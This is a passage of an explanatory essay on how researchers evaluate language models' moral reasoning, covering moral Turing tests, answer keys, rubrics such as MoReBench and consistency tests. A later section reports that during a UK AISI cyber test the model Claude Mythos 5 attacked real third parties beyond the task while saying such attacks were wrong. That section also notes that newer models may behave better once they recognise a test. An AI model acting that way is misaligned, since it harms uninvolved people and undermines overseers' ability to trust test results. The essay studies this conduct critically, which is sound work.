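Ethics has no agreed set of correct answers, but researchers can compare a machine's answers to moral questions with people's. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed doing this with a version of Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge questions a person and a computer in writing and tries to tell which is which. In their moral Turing test, the questions are about right and wrong, and the machine passes if judges can't tell its answers from the person's.

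A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a person would. If the daughter in the dementia case asked both her brother and a chatbot for advice, and one reply was far more thoughtful than her brother had ever been, she would know the chatbot wrote it. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which answers are morally better. The machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the person's.

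Both versions involve the same steps, and a choice at any step can change the outcome. Researchers choose cases, collect answers from people and from a model, hide who wrote what, ask judges to rate the answers or guess their source, and analyse the results.

### The first test of a language model

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed was the first systematic test of either kind. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first answer to each. One act was holding a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student whose answer they kept wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and had bad intentions from the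 start. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

The judges, 286 American adults, read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each pair, they picked the better answer on ten qualities or stated no preference. GPT-4's lead on a quality is the number of pairs in which a judge preferred its answer minus the number in which the judge preferred the student's. The median lead was 3 for intelligence, 2 for rationality and for agreement with the answer, and 1 for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and seeming a better person. The judgments showed no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, but by a modest margin. A lead of 3 could mean that a judge preferred GPT-4's answer in six pairs and the student's in three, with no preference in one.

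The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked the judges to identify it. They were correct about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Only seven judges had suspected a computer beforehand. When asked how the two kinds of answer differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Aharoni and colleagues think the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may also have helped the judges identify them, the problem that the comparative version avoids.

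The judges also rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. Their average rating was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint, even though they had just preferred a computer's moral explanations to the best ones from a philosophy class.

### Choosing the cases

Half the acts in this test were clear wrongs like armed robbery, and the other half were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. These easy cases let judges compare explanations, but they don't show how well a model reasons when considerations conflict.

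For harder cases, Danica Dillion and colleagues used The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. In a study published in 2025, they had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 of these dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. There was no significant difference in nuance.

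Testing a model on published cases risks leakage, because its training data may include both the dilemma and Appiah's answer. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, note that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of Dillion's dilemmas. For their own comparison, they used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Repeating their test with a current model would require newer columns, because those 20 have been public for years.

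Even a new case can be too easy a test if the moral problem is already identified. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much difference this makes. They first gave six language models 12 short cases from earlier research, and judges rated every model as good as or better than ordinary people on every measure. They then wrote 12 new cases that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these cases, several of the models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

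A version for the daughter's case might place her father's question in the middle of a page of notes about his pills, his breakfast and a late delivery. The experiment tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well have caught up.

### Choosing the people to beat

The right comparison is with ordinary people if the claim is that a chatbot gives better advice than the friend a user would otherwise have asked, and with ethicists if the claim is expert-level reasoning. In either case, the human writers have to make an effort. Aharoni and colleagues made the test harder for GPT-4 by selecting the best student answers, and Kilov and colleagues likewise chose the best of four to six human answers to each of their published cases.

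*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) did not select in this way. It asked 30 people to each decide what to do in 60 scenarios and justify every decision. The scenarios included the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. A person working for a survey fee has little reason to write well by the fiftieth justification, whereas boredom doesn't affect a model's answers.

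Appiah was trying to give good advice, but he is one person, and he writes for a newspaper's readers as well as for whoever sent the letter. A hospital ethicist talking to the daughter would probably ask more questions and spend less time polishing the prose. Beating a column is therefore weaker evidence of expert-level advice than the phrase "outperforms an expert ethicist" suggests.

### Matching the style

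GPT-4's answers in the 2024 test were on average 25% longer than the students', even though the researchers had capped their length. Longer, more polished answers can seem better reasoned than they are. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study, attributes the model's higher ratings to its style. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain only part of its advantage.

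Aharoni and colleagues had reason to leave the style alone, because they wanted to know how people would react to the answers a chatbot normally gives, which are usually long and fluent. But researchers who want to know whether the reasoning is better have to remove the difference in style. Meincke and colleagues did this by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model to follow. Judges who saw both pieces of advice, unlabelled, still chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

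Garcia and colleagues found that judges agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's in the most emotionally charged scenarios, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. The researchers then had a model shorten the AI's answers and add typing errors until they matched the human answers in length and number of errors. New judges found the rewritten answers harder to identify as the AI's and did not prefer them to people's.

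This is weaker evidence than it seems that style produced the preference, for two reasons. The rewriting instructions called for simple language, no abstract concepts and fewer than 120 characters, which left little room for reasons, so the rewrites may have lost substance as well as style. The researchers also rewrote answers only from the older of their two models, for which the judges had shown no significant preference when it was considered by itself. They did not rewrite the newer model's answers, which the judges had clearly preferred.

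A better experiment would have an editor rewrite the model's advice in Appiah's style and Appiah's advice in the model's, keeping every reason in both. If judges still preferred the advice with the model's reasons, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had reasoned better. Style would be the explanation if they instead preferred Appiah's reasons written in the model's style.

Failing the original test is also weak evidence of poor moral reasoning, because judges can recognize an AI by its style. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, judges correctly identified the source 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. One giveaway was the word "appropriate", which the models tended to repeat from the question. This habit has nothing to do with morality, and a developer could remove it quickly.

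### Choosing the judges

Most of these studies recruited members of the public online. They are cheap to recruit, and their opinions matter if the question is whether people will find the advice acceptable. Gary Marcus objects to using their opinions to measure its quality. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he said that someone reading quickly might have legitimate reasons for finding it hard to accept an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. He thinks it would be wrong to treat the average of such reactions as more reliable than Appiah's judgment.

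Some judges read quickly. Meincke and colleagues discarded any response given within 20 seconds of the dilemma appearing, which removed 46 of the 309 responses from their panel of business students and none from their expert panel of academics and clergy.

The experts are the most interesting judges in this literature, but only 11 of them chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's. They preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the business students and 59.6% for the online panel. The margin of error for the experts runs from about 34% to 75%, which is wide enough to include a clear preference for either. This is some evidence against the idea that experts would easily recognise GPT-4's advice as worse, but it doesn't establish that they consider the two equal.

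Researchers also have to decide whether to tell the judges who wrote what. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, people chose the AI's advice 53.7% of the time when it was unlabelled and 46.8% when it was labelled. Labelling identical advice lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points, which is a good reason to hide the source when measuring quality. Another group, who saw only the dilemmas, wanted AI advice 27.4% of the time. That figure is harder to compare with the others, because the researchers asked this group whose advice they would prefer to receive but asked the other groups which advice was more useful.

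Garcia and colleagues found a similar prejudice. Their judges agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them. But the judges were guessing the source, so some may have attributed an answer to an AI because they disliked it.

### Reading the results

Kilov and colleagues' judges compared two answers at a time, and the researchers combined the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each competitor a score β, such that

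P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The researchers set the human score at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying morally relevant features in the published cases, the highest score of any model on any measure. By the formula, a judge would have preferred GPT-4o's answer to the human one only 58% of the time. Headlines about AI "outperforming" people on ethics are usually based on margins of about this size.

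The judges also disagreed with one another a good deal. On average, 72% of those who made the same comparison sided with the majority. About a dozen judges made each comparison, and if a dozen people toss coins, the larger side averages 61%. The judges therefore agreed more than they would have by chance, but their agreement was much weaker than it looks from the 72% alone.

An average can also hide the cases where a model does badly. In four of the 20 dilemmas, Meincke and colleagues found that people who had read its advice favoured the AI less than people who had read no advice. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as one about moving someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah told the reader plainly what to do while GPT-4's advice was abstract. Rare, serious failures are even harder to detect. If a model gives terrible advice once in a thousand conversations, a test with 20 dilemmas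 has a 2% chance of including at least one such failure. Researchers would need about 3,000 dilemmas for a 95% chance.

A recently published comparison may have tested an old model, so it helps to check the model as well as the year of publication. Meincke and colleagues published in March 2026, but the students and experts in their study made the comparison in autumn 2023. Garcia and colleagues published in August 2026 but tested models from the GPT-3.5 family. No published comparison with human judges seems to have used a model from 2026. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked both newer models and philosophers to write criteria for scoring a moral analysis, but they used an AI model to compare the results.

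Newer models would probably do at least as well as GPT-4, but this kind of test may not be able to show how much better they are. Once judges find a model's advice about as good as Appiah's, the test can only detect further improvements that the judges can recognise.

### When a persuasive answer is wrong

Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, told Scientific American that it is hard to tell whether a model's moral advice appeals to people because of its content or its delivery. Persuasive delivery can itself convince people that the advice is good.

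In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. It argued for or against the sacrifice depending on the wording, in well-phrased paragraphs each time. The advice influenced the moral judgments of people who read it. A judge who saw only one answer could have rated it highly, whichever side it took, but the opposing answers can't both be right about the same case.

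Later models have had related faults. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and that their answers to yes-or-no questions were biased in a way that people's were not. A moral Turing test usually shows judges one answer per case, so they can't tell whether a differently worded question would have produced the opposite advice.

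Training a model to argue well doesn't necessarily improve its moral judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a model to write moral arguments that a judge model rated highly. The judge's ratings resembled those of human annotators. The trained model became more consistent, but its moral judgment did not improve.

### Whether imitation is the right standard

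Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to the whole approach because it is based on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, or by producing human-sounding answers from inadequate reasoning. The test also doesn't reward a machine for showing better moral performance than people. The comparative version solves this last problem, but judges who see only the finished answers can still be deceived and can't inspect the reasoning.

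Arnold and Scheutz recommend verification instead. Engineers would build a system that represents its norms explicitly and uses them to make decisions in a way others can follow. An inspector could then look up the norm the bedside speaker uses when a patient asks about a dead spouse, and check that the software obeys it.

Today's language models don't meet this demanding standard. Any norms they have are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. Verification also can't establish that the norms are good, since a speaker that provably never lies would tell the father every morning that his wife is dead.

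In *The Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends the test. One natural defence is that we also judge people by what they say. We don't examine a friend's brain before taking her advice, so it seems unfair to require such an examination for a machine.

But the daughter has more to go on than her friend's words. She has probably seen her friend keep a promise when it was inconvenient, and she can ask what her friend would say if the father's memory were better. Words alone can mislead even when the speaker is human. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The defence is a good argument for a long test with follow-up questions and a record of conduct, but a much weaker one for a test with ten short paragraphs and no chance to reply.

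### What a pass supports

Passing the comparative test is good evidence that a model gives acceptable verdicts, at least on cases like those in the test and to people like the judges. GPT-4 had reached this standard by 2023, so a forecast that AI will "pass a moral Turing test" by some future date may already have come true, unless it specifies a harder test.

The evidence that a model gives good reasons is weaker. Judges found the reasons convincing, but nobody has properly separated the quality of the reasons from the quality of the writing, and too few experts have taken part. A model that only predicted what people would approve of could also pass these tests, so researchers need consistency checks to find out whether a model is right for the right reasons.

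The test could penalize a model whose moral reasoning was better than people's. Judges in a slave-trading port in 1750 would presumably have failed a machine that condemned the trade, and today's judges could make a similar mistake about something that nearly everyone now accepts.

In these tests a model only writes, so a pass is no evidence of how it would act on its judgment when running the speaker by the father's bed.

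## Testing moral reasoning by answer keys, rubrics and consistency

A researcher who wants to score a model's moral reasoning without comparing it with a person's needs another standard, but ethics has no answer key. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that most rest on the assumption that each question has a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that reasonable people hold different moral views. Some researchers build a key from cases on which people agree. Others grade the reasoning rather than the verdict, check whether a model's verdicts are consistent with each other, or compare what it writes with what it does.

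### Keys built from human agreement

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, an early answer key of this kind. In one part, a model classifies short descriptions of a person's actions as clearly wrong or not. Crowdworkers supplied the labels, and the researchers avoided cases on which people were likely to disagree. The model's score is the share of its answers that match the labels.

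In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used such labels to train Delphi, a model that gives a short verdict on any act a user describes. They collected 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS, and left the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi project, argues that a model trained this way can at best mimic the population that supplied its data. The arithmetic of training shows why. Developers usually adjust such a model to make the logarithm of the probability it gives to each label as high as possible. Suppose 70% of crowdworkers would permit the daughter's lie to her father, and the model gives "permissible" a probability of q. Its average score is then

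0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The score is highest at q = 0.7, where it equals −0.61. A model that found a decisive argument against the lie and lowered q to 0.1 would score −1.64, and further training would move q back towards the crowd's judgement.

Kilov and colleagues also object to treating the ability to predict people's answers as moral competence. They compare it to a program that perfectly predicts what a class of ten-year-olds would write in an arithmetic test, which would have to reproduce the children's mistakes.

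Answer keys are still useful for catching gross failures, such as a model approving of poisoning a neighbour's dog, which can be marked wrong without a theory of ethics. But choosing only cases on which people agree excludes most of those that require weighing one consideration against another. A high score on ETHICS is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle the daughter's question. The dataset has also been public since 2020, so today's models have probably been trained on many of its answers.

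### Marking the reasoning with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score an open-ended answer. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies rubrics to ethics, with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria. The model advises a person in 58.6% of the scenarios and takes the role of an AI agent making its own decision in the rest.

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, most with doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, and another reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

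A tiny rubric for the daughter's case might have four criteria:

- notes that the father hears the news afresh each time (+3)
- asks whether he ever told his family not to lie to him (+2)
- suggests changing the subject (+1)
- recommends sedating him to stop the questions (−3)

The weights add up to 9 if we ignore the minus sign. A response that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the last earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of the 9 points, or 78 out of 100. A blank response would earn 3 points for not recommending sedation. In *MoReBench* as a whole, negative criteria carry about a tenth of the weight, so a blank response would score about 10 out of 100 by this method.

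The verdict doesn't directly affect the score, and Chiu and colleagues tested whether it does so indirectly. They had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. This method improves on answer keys because a model can disagree with the person who wrote the rubric and still score well. But the maximum score was 1, so even experts trying to reason well in about 500 words fell far short of it.

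The main results are for thinking traces, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards its answer. The table covers some of the 14 models and gives the percentage of criteria each one satisfied.

| Model | Identifying considerations | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
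| GPT-5 (high) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

Models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at logical process, which means explaining how competing considerations relate to one another. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. Claude Opus 4.1 lost marks for helpfulness because it tended to plan a balanced analysis and a "nuanced compromise" without proposing anything concrete.

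The ranking is less reliable than it looks in the table. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 release the full trace, while companies with closed models tend to release only a summary. A summary leaves out many considerations that appear in the full trace, so the grader can't give credit for them. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that full traces and summaries aren't strictly comparable, so Gemini's low scores may partly reflect what Google chose to publish.

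### Whether rubric scores follow general ability

If moral reasoning comes with general intelligence, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, models that are better at mathematics and coding should get higher rubric scores. Chiu and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared *MoReBench* scores with four well-known measures, which covered users' preferences, difficult questions from many fields, mathematics and coding. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. In the five model families that came in several sizes, the largest model never scored best, and in three of them the smallest did.

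This is weak evidence against Bentham's Bulldog, though. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.67. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models may score well because they have to spell out steps that large models can take implicitly. To correct for this, they divided each model's score by the average length of its responses in thousands of characters. The largest model then came first in four of the five families. But this correction is too crude to settle the matter, because it doubles a model's score for making the same points in half the space.

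Zhu and Lazar think the low scores have more to do with the rubrics than with the models. They asked models to write the rubric themselves, as the philosophers had done, and then checked how much of the philosophers' rubric each model had covered. Three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0%. Their ordinary answers to the same cases had scored only about 70, so the models could evidently identify many considerations that those answers left out. Such omissions are to be expected, because a good adviser doesn't mention everything that might be relevant.

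Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke *MoReBench*'s own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. Some combined two demands, such as requiring a plan to be both suitable and humane. After AI models rewrote these criteria to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Their reanalysis shows convincingly that a score of 70 doesn't mean a model is bad at moral reasoning, but it is less convincing as evidence that models are good at it. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' rubrics, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 89.0, within three points of the best. If small, older models do nearly as well as the leaders, the test probably measures something easy, such as listing the usual considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept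 that it can't show whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. AI models also did the rewriting and the scoring, and they might favor the sort of criteria that AI models satisfy.

### Why agreement between raters can mislead

A rubric is only as good as the people or programs that apply it, so researchers usually report how often two raters agree. The plain percentage can be very misleading. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers:

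| | Second rater: acceptable | Second rater: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: acceptable | 70 | 10 |
| First rater: unacceptable | 10 | 10 |

Each rater calls 80% of the answers acceptable, and they agree on 80% of them. But if both had handed out their 80 acceptances at random, they would have agreed that an answer was acceptable 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and that it was unacceptable 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

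κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here because the second rater rejected only 10 of the 20 answers that the first rejected, so the raters are a poor guide to which answers are bad. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would also agree with the first rater 80% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

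In *MoReBench*, two experts independently checked whether responses met the criteria. Their kappa was 0.75, which is high, so they usually agreed on whether a response had made a given point. This doesn't show that they would have chosen the same points or given them the same weights, and even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the points were the right ones. An AI model, GPT-oss-120b, graded the responses for the main results. Chiu and colleagues chose it over the slightly more accurate GPT-5 because it cost $1.91 to run on their sample instead of $156.12.

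### Changing the question to see whether the verdict moves

Consistency tests don't need an answer key because they compare a model's verdicts with each other. A researcher writes several versions of a case that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, and checks whether the verdict stays the same. If a model judges a daughter's lie permissible in one version and impermissible in another, at least one verdict is wrong, even if the researcher doesn't know which.

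Models have failed some very easy versions of this test. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change which one a model preferred. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the answers. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases that weren't very ambiguous.

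The best-known work of this kind is *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning they favoured doing nothing over acting.

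In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that every model except GPT-4o was biased towards answering "no", whichever course of action that meant. For example, a model might answer "no" both when the daughter asks, "Should I tell him that she died?" and when she asks, "Should I keep it from him?" The models showed both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. PsyPost reports that people showed neither bias in these dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues think the likely cause of the models' biases is the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

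The tendency to say "no" is clearly a mistake, but omission bias may not be. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who believes this will often prefer inaction. A model's strong omission bias may reflect a firmer commitment to that view than most people have. The bias would be a mistake if it disappeared when a researcher described the same choice differently, or if the model could give no reason for it.

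Even the cause of the "no" answers is hard to identify. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes-or-no question combines the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position. A model that answers "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" might be biased towards the word "no" or towards whichever option comes last. Flipping the question can't distinguish these explanations. A researcher would have to vary the word and its position separately, for example by printing "no" before "yes" in half the questions and using other words for the answers in some of them.

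Researchers also need to know how much a model's answers vary when the question stays the same, because chatbots usually have some randomness built in. If a model permits the lie in 70% of its answers to the same question, two of its answers will contradict each other 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A researcher who asked each version once and found contradictions in 42% of cases could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of the wording.

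A model can be perfectly consistent and still reason badly, since a program that always says "no, that would be wrong" never changes its verdict. A good test therefore includes changes that *should* matter. If the case is changed so that the father's memory is sound, the model ought to stop recommending the lie, and researchers should report how often it does so alongside how often it ignores irrelevant changes. Deciding which changes matter is itself a moral judgment. It is easy to judge that the labels on the options don't matter, but much harder to judge whether it matters that an act turned out badly through bad luck.

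Testers can also change a case by removing a fact that the verdict depends on. Kilov and colleagues complain that existing tests rarely check whether a model can tell that it needs more information. If the daughter doesn't mention whether her father ever asked for the truth, a wise friend would probably want to know before answering.

### Comparing what a model says with what it does

All of these tests score a model on what it writes. Even when a *MoReBench* scenario puts the model in the role of an autonomous agent, the model only has to describe its decision. An accident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to compare a model's statements with its actions.

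The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network. It had left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

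To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran the model in simulated copies of the original situation and also questioned it directly about that situation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A researcher who had only interviewed the model would have rated its moral judgment highly.

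The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but this looks more like a rationalisation than a belief that guided its actions. Its arguments for this were invalid, and it also attacked in cases where it stated, when asked, that real people would be harmed. A sincere belief that nobody was real might have excused it, since a person who sincerely believes she is playing a game isn't doing the same wrong as someone who knows she isn't.

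The targets in the replays really were simulated, so a model that concluded this was correct, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat the model's behaviour in such cases as important evidence of a failure, whatever its reasoning about simulations. That seems right, since the model had reasoned in the same way in the original attack, which was on a real person.

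Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, the models' good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to how they will act elsewhere. Researchers can't settle this by asking the models.

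The incident is also a narrow sample of conduct, since it involved one kind of task under deliberately permissive conditions. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* offers a much larger and more favourable sample. It argues that models decide well which requests from millions of users to answer and which to deflect, and that this is evidence of skill at a certain kind of normative reasoning. But companies train models heavily on exactly those decisions, and refusing a request takes one step. An agent in the middle of a long task has a goal that the right action would obstruct, and people also tend to depart from their principles in that situation.

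A question writer who cares about conduct could therefore ask how often a system does something it has separately called wrong. For the speaker by the father's bed, this would mean simulating thousands of mornings, with as few signs of a test as possible, and comparing what it tells the father with the advice it gives the daughter.

### The roadmap in Nature

In 2026 Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several universities published a roadmap in Nature for testing moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, describes the roadmap through an interview with coauthor Joshua May, a philosopher. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral competence from moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers on any basis. They expect competence to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for instance when helping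 a hospital decide who gets an organ transplant.

Haas and colleagues are concerned about imitation, because models have been trained on the standard moral test questions and decades of commentary on them. They propose new questions designed to keep models from guessing the expected answer. One involves an artificial insemination that results in a father who is also a half-brother. This can resemble incest even though no relatives have had sex, so a model that matches patterns may condemn it for a reason that doesn't apply. A new question only works once, though, because after publication it may end up in training data.

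The roadmap also addresses the number of considerations that can bear on one case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest writing each case with many replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and checking that only the relevant ones affect the answer. They would also repeat each case in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a brief open-ended reply instead of a multiple-choice answer. This design combines the consistency tests above, and its main drawback is the number of versions it requires. A case with ten parts that can each take two values has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, even without changes in wording.

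They don't think a clever test can solve the remaining problem, which is that moral norms legitimately differ between cultures. They suggest that a global initiative may be needed to develop evaluations specific to each culture. Such evaluations would stop researchers in California from marking down a model for advice that a family in Lagos or Osaka finds sensible, but someone would have to decide which cultural differences are legitimate.

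May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but thinks that future ones might.

### Whether a dissenting model could be shown to be right

If a model in a slave-trading port had objected to the trade in 1750, it would have failed any answer key built from local opinion. People in the port would still have had some ways to find out whether its objection had merit.

Many moral disagreements rest partly on facts. If merchants defended the slave trade by saying that captives travelled in decent conditions, the model's reply could have included the number who died on each voyage, which anyone with access to the ships' records could have checked. Today, a model's argument against a common way of killing lobsters might depend on the claim that lobsters feel pain, which biologists could investigate without settling any question of ethics.

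A model could also show that people's verdicts conflict with their own principles. The merchant would not have accepted the same treatment for his children, and the model could have prompted him to explain the difference. This could show that he has to change one of his views, but not which one, because he could have resolved the conflict by keeping the trade and giving up the principle.

People changing their minds after hearing the model's arguments would be some evidence in the model's favour, but persuasive writing can change minds in any direction. A fairer experiment would give one group the model's case and another group an equally well-written case for the opposite view, let both groups question the arguments, and check their views a year later. If people moved towards the model's view and stayed there, while the opposite case had no lasting effect, it would be harder to attribute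 the change to style. This still wouldn't be proof, because whole societies have been persuaded to adopt worse views and have held them for generations.

Showing that a model is right about a single consideration is much easier than showing that it is right about a verdict, because people can often recognise a consideration they had missed even when they disagree about what to do. In the 100 cases where Zhu and Lazar expected the philosophers to have the most to add, the rubrics from 11 models contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' rubrics lacked, while the philosophers' rubrics contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. The models raised deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers had not, and the philosophers raised it 23 times where the models had not. Zhu and Lazar used AI to count these points, and concede that some may not be moral considerations. A panel of philosophers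 could check by reading a mixed sample, without knowing the source of each point, and picking out the points that bear on the case.

Researchers could also test whether a model can get ahead of prevailing opinion on moral questions that people have since settled. They could train it only on text written before 1750, when the slave trade was widely accepted but a few Quakers had already condemned it in print, and ask whether the trade was wrong. The answer key would be today's opinion, but few people would object to that on slavery. If the model sided with the Quakers for reasons that abolitionists later made famous, its views would deserve serious consideration when it disagreed with nearly everyone about something today.

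## Testing theory building by asking models to repeat past discoveries

A rediscovery test checks whether a model trained only on text written before a scientific theory was discovered can find that theory itself. Researchers can compare the model's answer with the known theory, which they can't do when a model proposes a new one. The best-known version is the Einstein test, which uses general relativity as the discovery and 1911 as the cutoff. Demis Hassabis proposed it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he broadly expects AGI around 2030.

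Asking models to repeat past discoveries is a much better test of theory building than of AGI. Hassabis complained in New Delhi that today's systems are impressive in some areas but fail at simple mathematics. A system that rediscovered general relativity but could not fill in a tax return correctly would be uneven in the same way.

In other versions, the model must rediscover special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory in which all observers moving at constant speed measure the same speed of light but disagree about time. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese essay on AI and creativity, attributes a version with a 1901 cutoff to Hassabis. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests a 1905 cutoff.

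### Why a modern model can't take the test

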